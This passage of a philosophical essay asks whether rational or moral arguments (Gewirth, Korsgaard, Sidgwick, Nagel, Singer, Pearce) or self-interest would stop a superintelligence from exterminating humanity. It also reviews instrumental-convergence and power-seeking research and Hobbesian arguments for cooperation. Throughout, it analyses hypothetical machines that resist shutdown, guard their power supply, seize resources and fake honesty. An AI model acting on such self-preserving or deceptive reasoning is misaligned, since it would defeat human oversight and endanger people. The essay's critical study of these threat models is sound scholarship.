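5. So I have a right to freedom and well-being. *(disputed)*
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, so every such agent has it.

The right in step 5 is a "claim right", which means that other agents have a duty not to interfere. Gewirth concluded that every agent must respect the rights of others to freedom and well-being as well as its own, and he called this the "principle of generic consistency". He held that any agent who rejects the principle contradicts itself. If he was right, a superintelligence that exterminated us would be denying a principle it was committed to just by acting.

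Gewirth's full argument takes 380 pages and has divided philosophers. Kornai quotes the critic E. J. Bond, who complained that it turns wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence". Kornai replies that this is the argument's whole purpose. Another critic, Kai Nielsen, was so sure no such argument could work that he thought the only task was to find the mistake.

Step 5 is the best place to look for a flaw. Suppose two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can keep only one of them afloat. Each needs it to live, and so to achieve any purpose at all. Each will try to get it, but neither has to believe that the other has a duty to let go. Needing something gives me a motive to keep others away from it, but a right seems to require more. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that claiming a right makes sense only where people already have rules about rights.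 He compared claiming one anywhere else to presenting a cheque in a society without money.

Gewirth anticipated the reply that an agent might refuse to claim any rights. If I deny that others ought to leave me alone, he argued, I must accept that they may interfere with me. But I can't accept that, because I must have freedom and well-being. Bernard Williams answered in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that this argument works only against someone who is already laying down rules for everybody. A sailor who holds on to the plank doesn't have to think that the other man must leave it alone or that he may take it. Similarly, a machine could protect its power supply from people as it would from lightning, without asking whether they are permitted to cut it off.

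Gewirth could make step 5 much easier to accept by weakening "I have a right" to mean only that I must, from my own point of view, oppose any interference with me. But then step 6 would establish only that every agent must oppose interference with itself, which is compatible with a war between them. To protect us, the argument needs a right that gives other agents a duty, and my need alone doesn't seem to create that duty.

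### What the computer checked

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated Gewirth's argument into formal logic and checked it with Isabelle, a program for verifying proofs. They showed that the conclusion, that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being, follows from their axioms. They also used a program to find an example in which all the axioms hold, with one individual and two possible situations, which shows that the axioms do not contradict one another.

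This result is correct, but a proof checker can confirm only that a conclusion follows from its axioms and definitions. It can't tell us whether an agent must accept them. To make the argument valid, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add several premises that Gewirth had not stated in this form. The most important one says, in slightly simplified notation:

◇φ → O(φ | □Good(a, φ))

- φ is any state of affairs, such as my having freedom and well-being.
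- a is any agent.
- ◇φ means that φ is possible.
- □Good(a, φ) means that φ is necessarily good from a's point of view.
- O(φ | …) means that φ ought to be the case, given whatever follows the bar.

In words, the premise is that if something is possible and necessarily good for an agent, then it ought to be the case. The agent appears only in the part about what is good, so the "ought" isn't relative to the agent's point of view or addressed to anyone in particular. The premise therefore goes from what an agent needs to what ought to happen, which is very close to the inference that critics reject in step 5.

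The rest of the derivation is fairly simple:

1. My freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me, so I ought to have them.
2. Whatever ought to be the case ought to be possible, so it ought to be possible for me to have them.
3. By another added premise, something is impossible exactly when somebody interferes with it, so nobody ought to interfere with my having them.
4. By definition, that means I have a right to them.

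The premise about interference is odd if taken literally. A landslide can make it impossible for me to get home without anyone interfering. A more careful version might fix that, but the premise about goodness is a more serious problem. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can't do anything without electricity, so electricity is a necessary good from its point of view. The premise would commit it to thinking that it ought to have electricity, in a sense that gives other agents duties. The machine could deny this and still protect its power supply.

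Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the problems they found and fixed as minor, and they say they aimed to demonstrate a method, not to defend Gewirth. The method is useful here because anyone who rejects the conclusion now has to reject a specific axiom or definition.

### Kornai's plan to bind machines by proof

Kornai had proposed this kind of formal verification a few years earlier as a way to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. He wanted to "bind" AGIs to ethical principles in the same way that mathematical proofs bind them. For example, mathematicians have proved that it is impossible to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, so no machine will ever do it, however clever it is and whatever its goals. He wrote that if Gewirth's argument were free of errors, it would override Bostrom's orthogonality thesis for any AGI able to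 follow it.

The comparison fails because squaring the circle is impossible whether or not a machine believes the proof, whereas a machine with a flawless proof that killing people is wrong could still be physically able to kill them. A proof of Gewirth's principle could therefore show what a consistent agent must believe about rights, but we would need a further argument to show that the machine would act on those beliefs.

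Kornai recognizes part of this difficulty. He grants that the pain of contradicting oneself is "relatively mild" and that people live with contradictions all the time. But he hopes for a theorem showing that no system of logic can prove more than its rivals without also proving Gewirth's principle. Machines that respected the principle would then be more capable than those that didn't, which would give them an evolutionary advantage and let them restrain an AGI that behaved like Attila the Hun.

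He has no such theorem and calls this part of his paper speculative. Even if he had one, the most capable machines might prove the principle without following it. A strong reasoner can work out what a moral code requires and use that knowledge to predict how people who obey it will act.

### Korsgaard on public reasons

Korsgaard's own argument, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starts from the fact that people can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them.

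1. Because I can question my desires, I need reasons to act on them.
2. My reasons come from how I think of myself, for example as a parent, a friend or a doctor.
3. I could give up any of these roles, but as a being who reflects I need some such role, or I would have no reasons at all.
4. So if I take any of my reasons seriously, I must value my own humanity, the capacity to reflect and choose.
5. Reasons are public, so if my humanity gives me reasons, it gives them to you too, and yours gives them to me. *(disputed)*
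6. So I must value everyone's humanity.

If this argument is sound, a killer fails to value something in the victim that he must value in himself. Unlike Kant's universal law test, the argument would apply to killing out of hatred or to make paperclips, because it doesn't depend on what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

Step 4 is also open to doubt. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* argues that this chain of reasoning, known as the regress argument, can't provide the foundation she thinks it does. The argument also poorly describes a paperclip maximiser, which never looks for what makes its goal worth having and values its ability to choose only because choosing well leads to more paperclips.

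The argument depends most on the claim that reasons are public, since without it I could value my own humanity and ignore yours. Korsgaard modelled her defence of this claim on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language that only one person could understand. If I alone could know what my words meant, nothing would count as my using them wrongly. She thought that reasons can't be private either, and that we constantly treat them as shared. If you call my name, I normally stop, and if I walk on, I am ignoring you. If I am tormenting a stranger and he asks how I would like it if someone did that to me, I can't hear this as mere noise. I have to acknowledge that he is someone, and that if someone tormented me, I would think they had a reason to stop.

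Calling a reason "public" could mean that others can understand it or that they must share it. Wittgenstein's argument supports at most the claim that others can understand it. "Everyone has a reason to protect their own life" is a rule that anyone can learn and apply, and we can correct people who apply it wrongly, so it isn't private. But it gives me no reason to protect your life, just as the tennis players understand each other's reasons and still try to beat each other.

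Korsgaard is right that most people find the stranger's question hard to ignore, but they usually have some concern for others before anyone asks them such a question. A machine could understand the stranger's words, predict what he would say next, and know what he wanted it to feel, without taking his pain as a reason to stop.

### Agents and "shmagents"

Korsgaard later argued more generally that acting is a way of making oneself into a unified agent, and that nobody can do this without following the categorical imperative. This is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind us because following them is part of what it is to be an agent. Similarly, following the rules is part of playing chess, so someone who moves the pieces however they like isn't playing chess at all.

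David Enoch objected in 2006 that we can always ask why we should be agents. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, quotes Enoch's example of a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent but without the aim that supposedly makes someone an agent. When Korsgaard tells it that it isn't really acting, it answers that it is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play chess. If agency is similar, its norms bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that reason has to come from something other than agency.

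Ferrero replies that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. A player can stop playing chess and ask whether it is worth playing, but anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even someone considering suicide acts as an agent while deciding. A shmagent that argued with us would therefore undermine its own position, because arguing is an exercise of agency.

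Enoch answered in 2011 that being unable to avoid something doesn't show that we ought to do it. He added that the shmagent was a way of stating a problem for the theory, not a real opponent whom one could accuse of hypocrisy. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, thinks that Ferrero's reply survives these points, because inescapability only has to stop the shmagent's question from arising, and constitutivists can explain in some other way why the norms bind us. But Leffler revives the objection by arguing that a sophisticated shmagent could have practical reasons while remaining outside agency. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* defends the theory by denying that it requires anyone to have a reason to be an agent. The nature of agency might give agents reasons to act even without one.

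Most of this dispute is about whether a shmagent can coherently challenge us, but a machine could be dangerous without doing so. Ferrero accepts that there can be beings who are utterly indifferent to agency. He claims that such a being can't stand outside agency and demand a reason to enter it. A superintelligence could plan, predict and build factories without ever making that demand, and it would be no less dangerous if we classified it as a shmagent and its behavior as shmactions.

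A defender could define an agent more broadly, as anything that plans and weighs reasons. The machine would then count as an agent, but it would be harder to derive morality from the definition. Leffler reports a similar objection from the philosopher Evan Tiffany, who argued that the agency nobody can escape is too minimal to support strong norms. Leffler thinks this begs the question against constitutivists, who hold that agency involves much more. But constitutivists would have to show that every machine capable of destroying us is an agent in their richer sense. Ferrero defends only the claim that agency is inescapable and leaves aside whether it yields substantive norms.

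### Who the arguments would protect

Arguments from the nature of rational agency have trouble covering newborn babies, people with advanced dementia and dogs. All of them can suffer, but none can reflect on their purposes and choose among them. Kant thought that cruelty to animals was wrong because it makes us more likely to be cruel to people, but that might not apply to a machine. Gewirth spoke of "prospective" agents, and Kornai takes this to include people whose living conditions keep them from realising their potential for purposive action. The term may also include children, who will become agents if they live, but it doesn't obviously include someone who will never recover the ability to act.

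Korsgaard came to think that animals are ends in themselves too. She argued in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that when we treat our own good as worth pursuing, we value ourselves as beings for whom things can go well or badly, and animals are also such beings. This would cover everyone who can suffer. But it still requires a step from valuing myself as such a being to valuing others as such beings, so it has the same problem as the argument from public reasons. Arguments that start from suffering do not have to extend a protection for rational agents to other beings.

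Healthy adults could also lose their protection if a superintelligence set a high standard for agency. Kornai asks what would stop an AGI from deciding that humans don't meet it, just as people have often declared their enemies subhuman. He notes that we readily dismiss goldfish as automata if we believe the myth that they have a three-second memory. He considers building the ability to recognise agents into AGIs, or proving that every agent ought to give itself that ability, but he doesn't claim to have such a proof.

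Fuenmayor and Benzmüller include an axiom which implies that anyone who is an agent from their own point of view is an agent from every point of view. If the axiom is true, a machine that denied our agency would be mistaken, but the axiom does not provide a way to detect agents. Detection may be the easier part, since humans make plans and carry them out, and a superintelligence could hardly predict us well without noticing this. The danger is that it would use a stricter definition of agency that few humans could meet, such as one requiring an agent to be able to examine all its aims and make them consistent.

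### Would the machine have to care?

Suppose one of these arguments is sound and a superintelligence understands it. The machine would then see that exterminating us is inconsistent with something it is committed to, but it might still have no motive to stop.

Some inconsistencies make an agent worse at getting what it wants. The man with circular tastes in drinks kept paying to swap them. A paperclip maximiser with contradictory beliefs about steel would build worse factories, so it has a good reason to correct those beliefs. But a contradiction between its plans and a principle about rights might not reduce the number of paperclips it makes, and resolving that contradiction by sparing us would mean making far fewer.

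Even for people, inconsistency is not always a reason to change course. An author may believe every sentence in her book and also reasonably believe that it contains at least one mistake. Her beliefs can't all be true, but she has no better option than to keep them and publish the book. Logic also doesn't determine which of two conflicting commitments to give up. A machine that noticed a conflict between claiming rights for itself and denying them to humans could stop claiming rights. Gewirth would object that it can't stop claiming them while it continues to act, but if he is right, the machine would just remain inconsistent.

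Kornai quotes Robert Nozick's remark that a person who is willing to be called irrational "can skip away happily". He counters with the view of Kierkegaard and Sartre that failing to be at one with oneself is despair, the greatest blow a person can suffer. That may be true for some people, but many seem to bear such inner conflict quite well. Inner conflict would give a machine a reason to change only if the machine cared about its own integrity.

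Designers could try to make a machine care about consistency by giving it a final goal of removing every contradiction between its principles and its actions. A sound proof that killing contradicts its principles would then have some influence on what it did. But the machine might remove the contradiction by changing its principles, so its designers would also have to make it prefer to change its actions.

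## Impartiality and the understanding of suffering

Gewirth and Korsgaard start from what an agent commits itself to by acting, while other philosophers start from what it knows. Each of us is one of billions of beings who can suffer, and other people's toothaches hurt them about as much as ours hurt us. These philosophers hold that anyone who fully understands this will give weight to everyone's suffering, and that a mind indifferent to suffering has an inaccurate picture of the world. A superintelligence should have a very accurate picture, so on their view it ought to care about us.

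### The point of view of the universe

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), looked for moral principles as certain as the axioms of mathematics. He began with fairness: an action that is right for one person is right for any similar person in similar circumstances. Next came prudence. An hour of pain next year matters as much as an hour of pain today, except that it may be less certain, because a mere difference in time is no reason to care less. A person's good as a whole takes in every part of her life. Sidgwick thought that we form the idea of universal good in a similar way, by putting together the good of all human or sentient beings. He then found two more principles self-evident:

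1. From the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's, unless more good is likely in one case than in the other.
2. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, as far as it can achieve it, and not only at some part of it.

It follows that each of us ought to care about anyone else's good as much as our own.

The first principle does not protect anybody by itself. A paperclip maximiser can agree that no one's good matters more than anyone else's, because it gives no weight to anyone's good, including its own. The second principle does rule out this indifference, but an indifferent agent is the least likely to find that principle self-evident.

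Sidgwick was also unable to refute egoism, the view that each person ought to aim only at their own happiness. If an egoist says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, he has to admit that other people's happiness is good too. But he can avoid this by claiming only that his happiness is what he has reason to pursue. Sidgwick thought the distinction between one individual and another was "real and fundamental", and did not see how to prove that it shouldn't affect what a person ultimately aims at.

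Sidgwick thought that even someone who accepts the principle of benevolence could hold that it is irrational to sacrifice his own happiness. Morality would be completely rational only if we could show that benevolence and self-interest never conflict. Philosophers call this problem the "dualism of practical reason".

In *The Decline of Egoism*, Shaver says that many later philosophers attacked egoism, mostly with poor arguments. He defends one objection, that facts other than the agent's own interest can justify an action or make it right. For example, the reason to pull a child out of a pond seems to be that she is drowning, whatever the rescuer gets out of it. This is a good reason to reject egoism, but it works by reminding us of something we already believe. The paperclip maximiser is not an egoist, and rejecting egoism would not give it a reason to care about the child.

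### One person among others

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to prove what Sidgwick had taken as self-evident. He distinguished two kinds of reasons, now usually called "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral". If everyone has a reason to relieve their own pain, that reason is agent-relative, since it tells me to relieve mine and you to relieve yours. If everyone has a reason to relieve pain, whoever is in pain, that reason is agent-neutral. Nagel wanted to show that anyone who accepts the first kind must accept the second. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, explains his central idea, which runs roughly as follows:

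1. My pain gives me a reason to want it to stop.
2. I can also think of myself impersonally, as one person among others who are equally real.
3. If a stranger tormented me, I would resent it, and I would think that he had a reason to stop.
4. To him, I am just somebody. So I must think that anybody's pain gives other people a reason to stop it. *(disputed)*
5. So other people's pain gives me a reason to stop it.

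Nagel thought that anyone who denied that one person's suffering gives everyone a reason to prevent it was treating other people as less than fully real. But a burglar doesn't doubt that the householder has a mind. He waits until she is asleep because he knows she would be frightened and call the police. He can believe everything true about her experiences and still think that her fear gives only her a reason to prevent it.

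The third step is also doubtful for a machine, which could fight off an attacker without thinking that he had a reason to stop. And the argument starts from the agent's own pain, so it does not apply to a machine that feels none.

Nicholas Sturgeon published a detailed criticism of Nagel's argument in 1974. Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, calls it decisive and reports that Nagel gave up the argument. Nagel also came to think that some reasons are purely agent-relative. For example, your desire to climb Kilimanjaro may give you a good reason to climb it without giving anyone else a reason to help you. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, claims that any argument like Nagel's original one must fail.

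Thomas tries to revive it with a thought experiment about an omniscient being that has no identity of its own, controls everyone's actions and knows exactly what it is like to be each person. This being would have no reason to favour one person, A, over another. If it then "jumps" into A's mind, it seems to learn that it is A, and so to gain a reason to favour A. But it already knew that A has the experience of being A, so Thomas concludes that it has learned nothing new and gained no new reason.

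Learning who you are can matter even if you learn nothing else. A hotel guest may know that the person in room 12 has to get out because of a fire. When she realises that she is that person, she leaves. This shows only that such knowledge can affect what someone should do, so Thomas could still deny that it justifies favouring oneself.

A bigger problem is that Thomas gives his omniscient being no values. He explains that it treats people equally because it has no reason to do otherwise, which is different from having a reason to promote everyone's interests. So this being knows every pain from the inside and, as far as the thought experiment goes, has no reason to relieve any of it. If Thomas is right, perfect knowledge would remove favouritism without making the being care about anyone.

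### The burn ward

Nagel later defended the agent-neutral badness of pain without claiming that anyone who denies it contradicts himself. In *The limits of objectivity*, a lecture published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he asks us to look from the outside at someone about to touch a hot stove, and to try not to judge that this person has a reason to avoid it. He then imagines a man in hospital with severe burns who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour has the same reason. But the man asks how his neighbour's pain could give anyone else a reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller, a question Nagel calls "crazy".

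If the man in the next bed is in agony, it will seem obvious to most people that this is bad and that anyone who could easily help has a reason to do so. Rachels (2002) examined several arguments from Nagel's work for the view that one person's pain gives everyone a reason to end it, and thought that all but one of them "fail utterly". The example may still be more convincing than any of those arguments, just as we can be surer that torture is wrong than of any theory that explains why.

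The example's implications for a superintelligence depend on why the neighbour's pain matters to others. Nagel sometimes writes as if suffering were bad in itself, whether or not anyone cares about it. Korsgaard prefers to say that it is bad for everyone because it is bad for the sufferer, and that people come to share each other's ends through the attitude they take towards one another. On her account, a machine that does not take this attitude towards us might not share our reasons. If suffering is bad in itself, our pain gives the machine a reason whatever its attitude, but it might not see that reason or might ignore it.

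Nagel concedes that Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger may be free of contradictions and false expectations. He still considers the man unreasonable, but a machine that was unreasonable in the same way would be no less dangerous for it.

### Singer's escalator

Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, argues that reasoning could lead to impartial concern even in a mind that starts without it. He compares reasoning to an escalator that rises out of sight. Once we step on, we can't choose where it will take us. For example, the people who first counted by cutting notches in a stick didn't know that counting would lead to square roots and calculus.

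He thinks ethics developed in a similar way:

1. Our ancestors lived in groups and cared mainly about their relatives and about those who returned favours.
2. When they learned to talk and reason, they had to justify their conduct to the group. Someone who took another person's nuts couldn't just say "because I benefit". He needed a reason that others could accept, such as that the best warriors deserve more.
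3. This taught them to see their own interests as one set among many, no more important than the rest of the group's.
4. The same reasoning applies to the group itself. If "because it's me" is no justification, neither is "because it's my society".
5. It also applies to our species, so the circle of concern should take in every being that can feel pleasure or pain.

Such progress can be slow. Singer quotes an Athenian gravestone from the fifth century BC for a man who had killed seven enemies and yet "brought sorrow to no one among all men". In 1790, French revolutionaries abolished a law against foreigners inheriting property because they considered it contrary to human brotherhood. Napoleon's legal code soon limited the right to inherit to foreigners whose countries gave the French the same right, and France lifted this restriction only in 1819.

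Singer argues that any rational being can, in principle, come to see that its interests are no more important than the similar interests of others. He expected rational, social beings in other galaxies to move towards impartiality too. But in his account, this reasoning starts among people who need to justify themselves to one another. A superintelligence might not be social in this sense, and if it did not need our approval, it would not have to justify anything to us.

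A superintelligence could also avoid the inconsistency that is supposed to lead it to impartiality. Singer's contradiction arises when a person claims that her conduct is right and someone else's is wrong, demands reasons that go beyond her own benefit, and then appeals to the benefit of her own society. Like Gewirth's argument, this doesn't apply to an agent that makes no claims about right and wrong and only tries to get what it wants.

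Singer grants that a person can, without inconsistency, pursue self-interest in private and use impartial arguments in public to impress others. He thinks most people would find such a life uncomfortable, because they sympathise with others and have emotional ties to their community. He also argues that people dislike inconsistency for its own sake, and so can come to value impartial reasoning that they first used only to justify themselves. This is a plausible account of humans, but a machine need not have any of these feelings.

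Helping strangers who can't return the favour puts the helper at a disadvantage, so natural selection should have eliminated it. Singer suggests that it survived because the ability to see reasons for wider concern is part of the general ability to reason, which is too useful to lose. If he is right, it may be hard to build a mind that reasons brilliantly but can't understand impartial ethics.

Even if a superintelligence understood suffering, it might not act on that understanding. Singer points out that 94 percent of people in Britain did not give blood, and that many of them surely reasoned as well as the donors. He also mentions criminals who reason brilliantly for selfish ends. Evolution could have left people able to see the reasons for helping strangers but only weakly inclined to act on them.

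In a 2011 afterword, Singer withdrew a central part of his argument. The fact that my interests are one set among many does not imply that they are no more important than anyone else's, because that is a judgment about what matters, not a description of the world. Singer had denied that such judgments could be objectively true, so he could not consistently treat this one as a truth that reason discovers. He became more sympathetic to the idea of objective moral truths, but accepted that someone can recognise a reason to help and have no desire to do so.

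### Feeling someone else's pain

Pearce tries to show that understanding suffering leads to caring about it. He thinks what suffering feels like is an objective feature of the world, so a mind that can't represent it is ignorant of something, however good it is at physics. His "full-spectrum" superintelligence would understand experiences from the inside as well as it understood everything else.

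Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone being touched feel a touch on their own body. A superintelligence with a much more powerful version would feel our pain as its own, so Pearce concludes that it could not wantonly hurt us. He accepts that sociopaths know about their victims' suffering and do not care, but he thinks that they, and to a lesser degree the rest of us, fail to grasp what that suffering is like. He argues that evolution has given each of us the illusion of being at the centre of the world, and that a superintelligence would be free of it.

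Pearce is partly right. People often find it easier to be cruel if they avoid thinking about what their victims feel, and many would change their behaviour if they felt it themselves. But he treats modelling a feeling as the same thing as sharing it. Modelling a feeling means representing it well enough to predict its causes and effects, while sharing it means feeling it oneself. A vet can tell from the way a horse stands that its back hurts, predict how it will react to a saddle and choose the right drug without feeling any pain in her own back.

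A skilled torturer also models pain. He has to know what his victim dreads, how much she can stand before she faints, and which threats will make her talk. If he understood pain less well, he would be worse at torture. Pearce could reply that the torturer knows many facts about pain but does not grasp the pain itself. Yet a torturer may have suffered the same treatment and remember it clearly. A sadist may choose a method because he knows from experience how much it hurts.

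Defenders can answer that a memory of pain is only a faint copy, and that the torturer would stop if he felt the pain as vividly as his victim does. He probably would, but his own pain would be the reason, and he could end that pain in other ways. He could break the connection to his victim, as people turn off the news when it upsets them, or kill the victim quickly. He might also put up with the pain for something he wants more, as marathon runners do.

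Pearce can reply that breaking the connection would make the machine ignorant again. This matters if the machine wants complete knowledge for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser wants knowledge only to make paperclips, so it could keep a model that predicts human behaviour and stop feeling the pain.

G Gordon Worley III made a related objection in a comment on Pearce's essay. Humans may feel empathy because they understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. A superintelligence need not work this way. If it simulated someone's brain in great detail, the simulation might suffer too, but the part of the superintelligence that makes plans could remain indifferent to both the person and the simulation.

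A reply to Worley in the same discussion argues that if the boundary between you and me is an illusion, any reason I have to avoid my own pain is equally a reason to avoid yours. This directly answers Sidgwick's egoist, who relies on that boundary. But this view of personal identity is very controversial, and it would not help with a machine that does not care even about its own experiences.

### A superintelligence that feels nothing

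A superintelligence might have no experiences. Pearce thinks this is true of any program running on a conventional digital computer, and that such a machine could neither know nor care what suffering is like. Other philosophers think digital machines could be conscious. But if Pearce is right that they can't be, his argument gives no reason to expect a digital superintelligence to spare humanity.

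The machine would be ignorant of something, but this need not make it less dangerous. It could learn from medical books what injures people and from history what frightens them. According to the reply to Worley, an AI without experiences could still take over the world, and its weakness is that it could not explore new kinds of experience. This would limit an AI trying to understand consciousness, but it would hardly hinder one trying to make paperclips.

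According to an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, superintelligences can reliably benefit us only if they understand from the inside what it is like to have goals, pleasures and relationships. This may be true of giving people good lives, which requires a detailed understanding of what matters to them, but exterminating them requires much less.

However, good conduct is possible without feeling. People born unable to feel physical pain can understand that injuries hurt others and want to help. They have other feelings, while a machine might have none, but Pearce allows that even an unfeeling machine could behave well towards sentient beings if people programmed it to. Its good behaviour would then come from its goal, and it would only need to recognise suffering reliably, not feel it.

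### Concern for everyone who can suffer

If any of these arguments worked for beings in general, it would support concern for all of them, not for humans in particular. Pearce writes that a full-spectrum superintelligence would be no more specially friendly to humans than to Aryans. He finds it unclear why a benevolent one would want "omnivorous killer apes" to keep living in their present form.

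People kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year, so an impartial superintelligence would have a strong reason to interfere with us. It would not have to kill anyone to do so, since it might invent meat that people liked as much and that didn't require killing animals. But it would not let our preferences alone decide whether it interfered.

Equal concern also allows some lives to be more valuable than others. Singer gives the same weight to a mouse's pain as to a similar pain in a human, but he adds that humans have interests in ideas, education and future plans that mice can't have. This reasoning favours us over mice, and it could favour a being with much richer interests over us.

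Concern about suffering might not rule out killing us painlessly. Pearce's superintelligence could not wantonly hurt anyone, but he allows that it might rearrange a person's matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel", and it is doubtful whether that person would still exist afterwards. A machine would object to painless extermination only if it cared about the good its victims would otherwise have enjoyed. That good matters under Sidgwick's principles, but they also allow a machine to favour whoever is likely to enjoy more of it. This is why some utilitarians can see a case for replacing humanity with happier beings.

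## Self-interest as a reason not to kill

A machine indifferent to our suffering might still spare us if killing us would be bad for the machine. Fear of prison or revenge stops some people from killing when their consciences would not. If exterminating humanity always left the killer worse off, it would be irrational even by Hume's standard, and nobody would need to prove that one person's pain matters to everyone else.

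### Why an indifferent machine might kill

Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that some intermediate aims help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He lists survival, goal preservation, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Humans affect several of these aims because we could switch a machine off or build a rival to it, and our bodies, farms and power stations contain matter that it could use for something else.

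A modest goal would not necessarily make a machine safer. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to check that there are 32. Each check would achieve less than the one before, but an agent with no better use for the resources would have no reason to stop.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) works out how much we can predict about an agent without knowing its final goals. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it could bring about and how reliably it could do so. If one option would let an agent with random goals do everything that another would and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

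Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and then the prediction can fail. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the rest at a sixth each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option because it can rule that outcome out, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second because it raises the chance of getting that outcome from a third to a half. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict what an unknown agent will do.

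Tarsney's results are more worrying for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost certainly. An agent with nearly any goal would find such power attractive, and a superintelligence is the agent most likely to have the chance to get it. But he leaves open when an agent that seeks power would also take it from others. In a group of friends ordering a pizza, for example, everyone might be so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, and we would not give way to a superintelligence that tried to build over our homes.

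### How far the critics get

Gallow also assumes that a superintelligence has random desires, and he finds no general bias towards survival or resources. He does find that it would tend to keep its desires, leave less to chance and make choices that allow more choices later. The last tendency can lead it to risk its survival. Suppose it can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with playing, so a machine with random desires will probably play.

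Even if a bias makes extermination more likely than some alternative, extermination may still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. In an online discussion of plans to seek power, Gallow said that two of the biases he describes have opposite effects, since such plans are more numerous but also less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

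Gallow's model assumes that how much the machine likes one possible world tells us nothing about how much it likes another. Real goals usually have more structure. A machine that likes a world with a billion paperclips will probably like one with a billion and one even more, and extra steel helps it make them. Gallow's own figures aren't very reassuring either. He shows that a machine with random desires, making a single decision between four options, has at least a 12.5 percent chance of choosing any given one.

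Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the case for danger on the grounds that an agent would not necessarily do what would be useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that a machine would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

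Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, they showed that most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the possible states of its world favour avoiding shutdown, because an agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, while a running agent can reach many. Thorstad adds Dreamland to this world, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same reasoning, most arrangements of rewards now favour going to Dreamland. If a clever machine would see that Dreamland is much like being switched off, the number of states it can reach is a poor guide to what it will choose.

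The Dreamland objection seems right about arguments that simply count possible rewards. The bank example is less helpful here, because Thorstad is stopped by his scruples and the machine has none. Someone who cared only about money and was sure of getting away with it would rob the bank. Thorstad gives reasons to doubt that anyone will build a machine without scruples, including that language models already understand a good deal about morality. But if someone did build one, whether self-interest would stop it from killing would depend on what it stood to lose.

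### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes a character called the "Foole", who thinks it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever he would benefit. Hobbes answers that without a government nobody can survive alone, so everyone needs allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can keep them only if they fail to notice this about him, and it isn't sensible to rely on their mistakes to survive. If he cheats and things turn out well, he was lucky, but he still made a bad choice.

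This is a sensible warning to people, who differ fairly little in strength. Hobbes thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining forces with others. A superintelligence might need no allies except copies of itself and might be able to foresee every plot. Hobbes himself wrote that if any man had had irresistible power, he would have had no reason not to rule everyone as he saw fit.

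The philosopher David Gauthier developed the reply to the Foole in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A "straightforward maximiser" does whatever serves his interests best in each situation. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain more by cheating them. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, because other people can partly see what we are like and will exclude cheats from cooperation.

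An example from *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates this. A buyer has promised to pay and a seller to deliver, but no court will enforce the deal.

- If both keep their promise, each gets 3.
- If one cheats and the other doesn't, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0.
- If both cheat, each gets 1.

Each person does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both were honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that constrained maximisers always recognise one another and get 3 each when they meet. A cheat who meets one gets 5 if he fools her and 1 if she sees through him. If she sees through him more than half the time, he averages less than 3, so he would have done better to be honest.

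Like the earlier argument that sincere kindness serves one's own interests, this one fails for a machine that can fake honesty or doesn't need our trust. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and people too disabled to contribute. All of us might be unable to contribute anything useful to a superintelligence, and so be left out too.

### Cooperation that lasts

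Self-interest gives a simpler reason for honesty when the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly, because a victim of cheating can retaliate next time. T is the payoff from cheating an honest partner, R is the payoff from mutual honesty, and P is the payoff when both cheat. The discount factor, δ, is the value of a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now, so it is close to 1 for a patient agent.

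Suppose each party is honest until the other cheats, and then never trusts them again.

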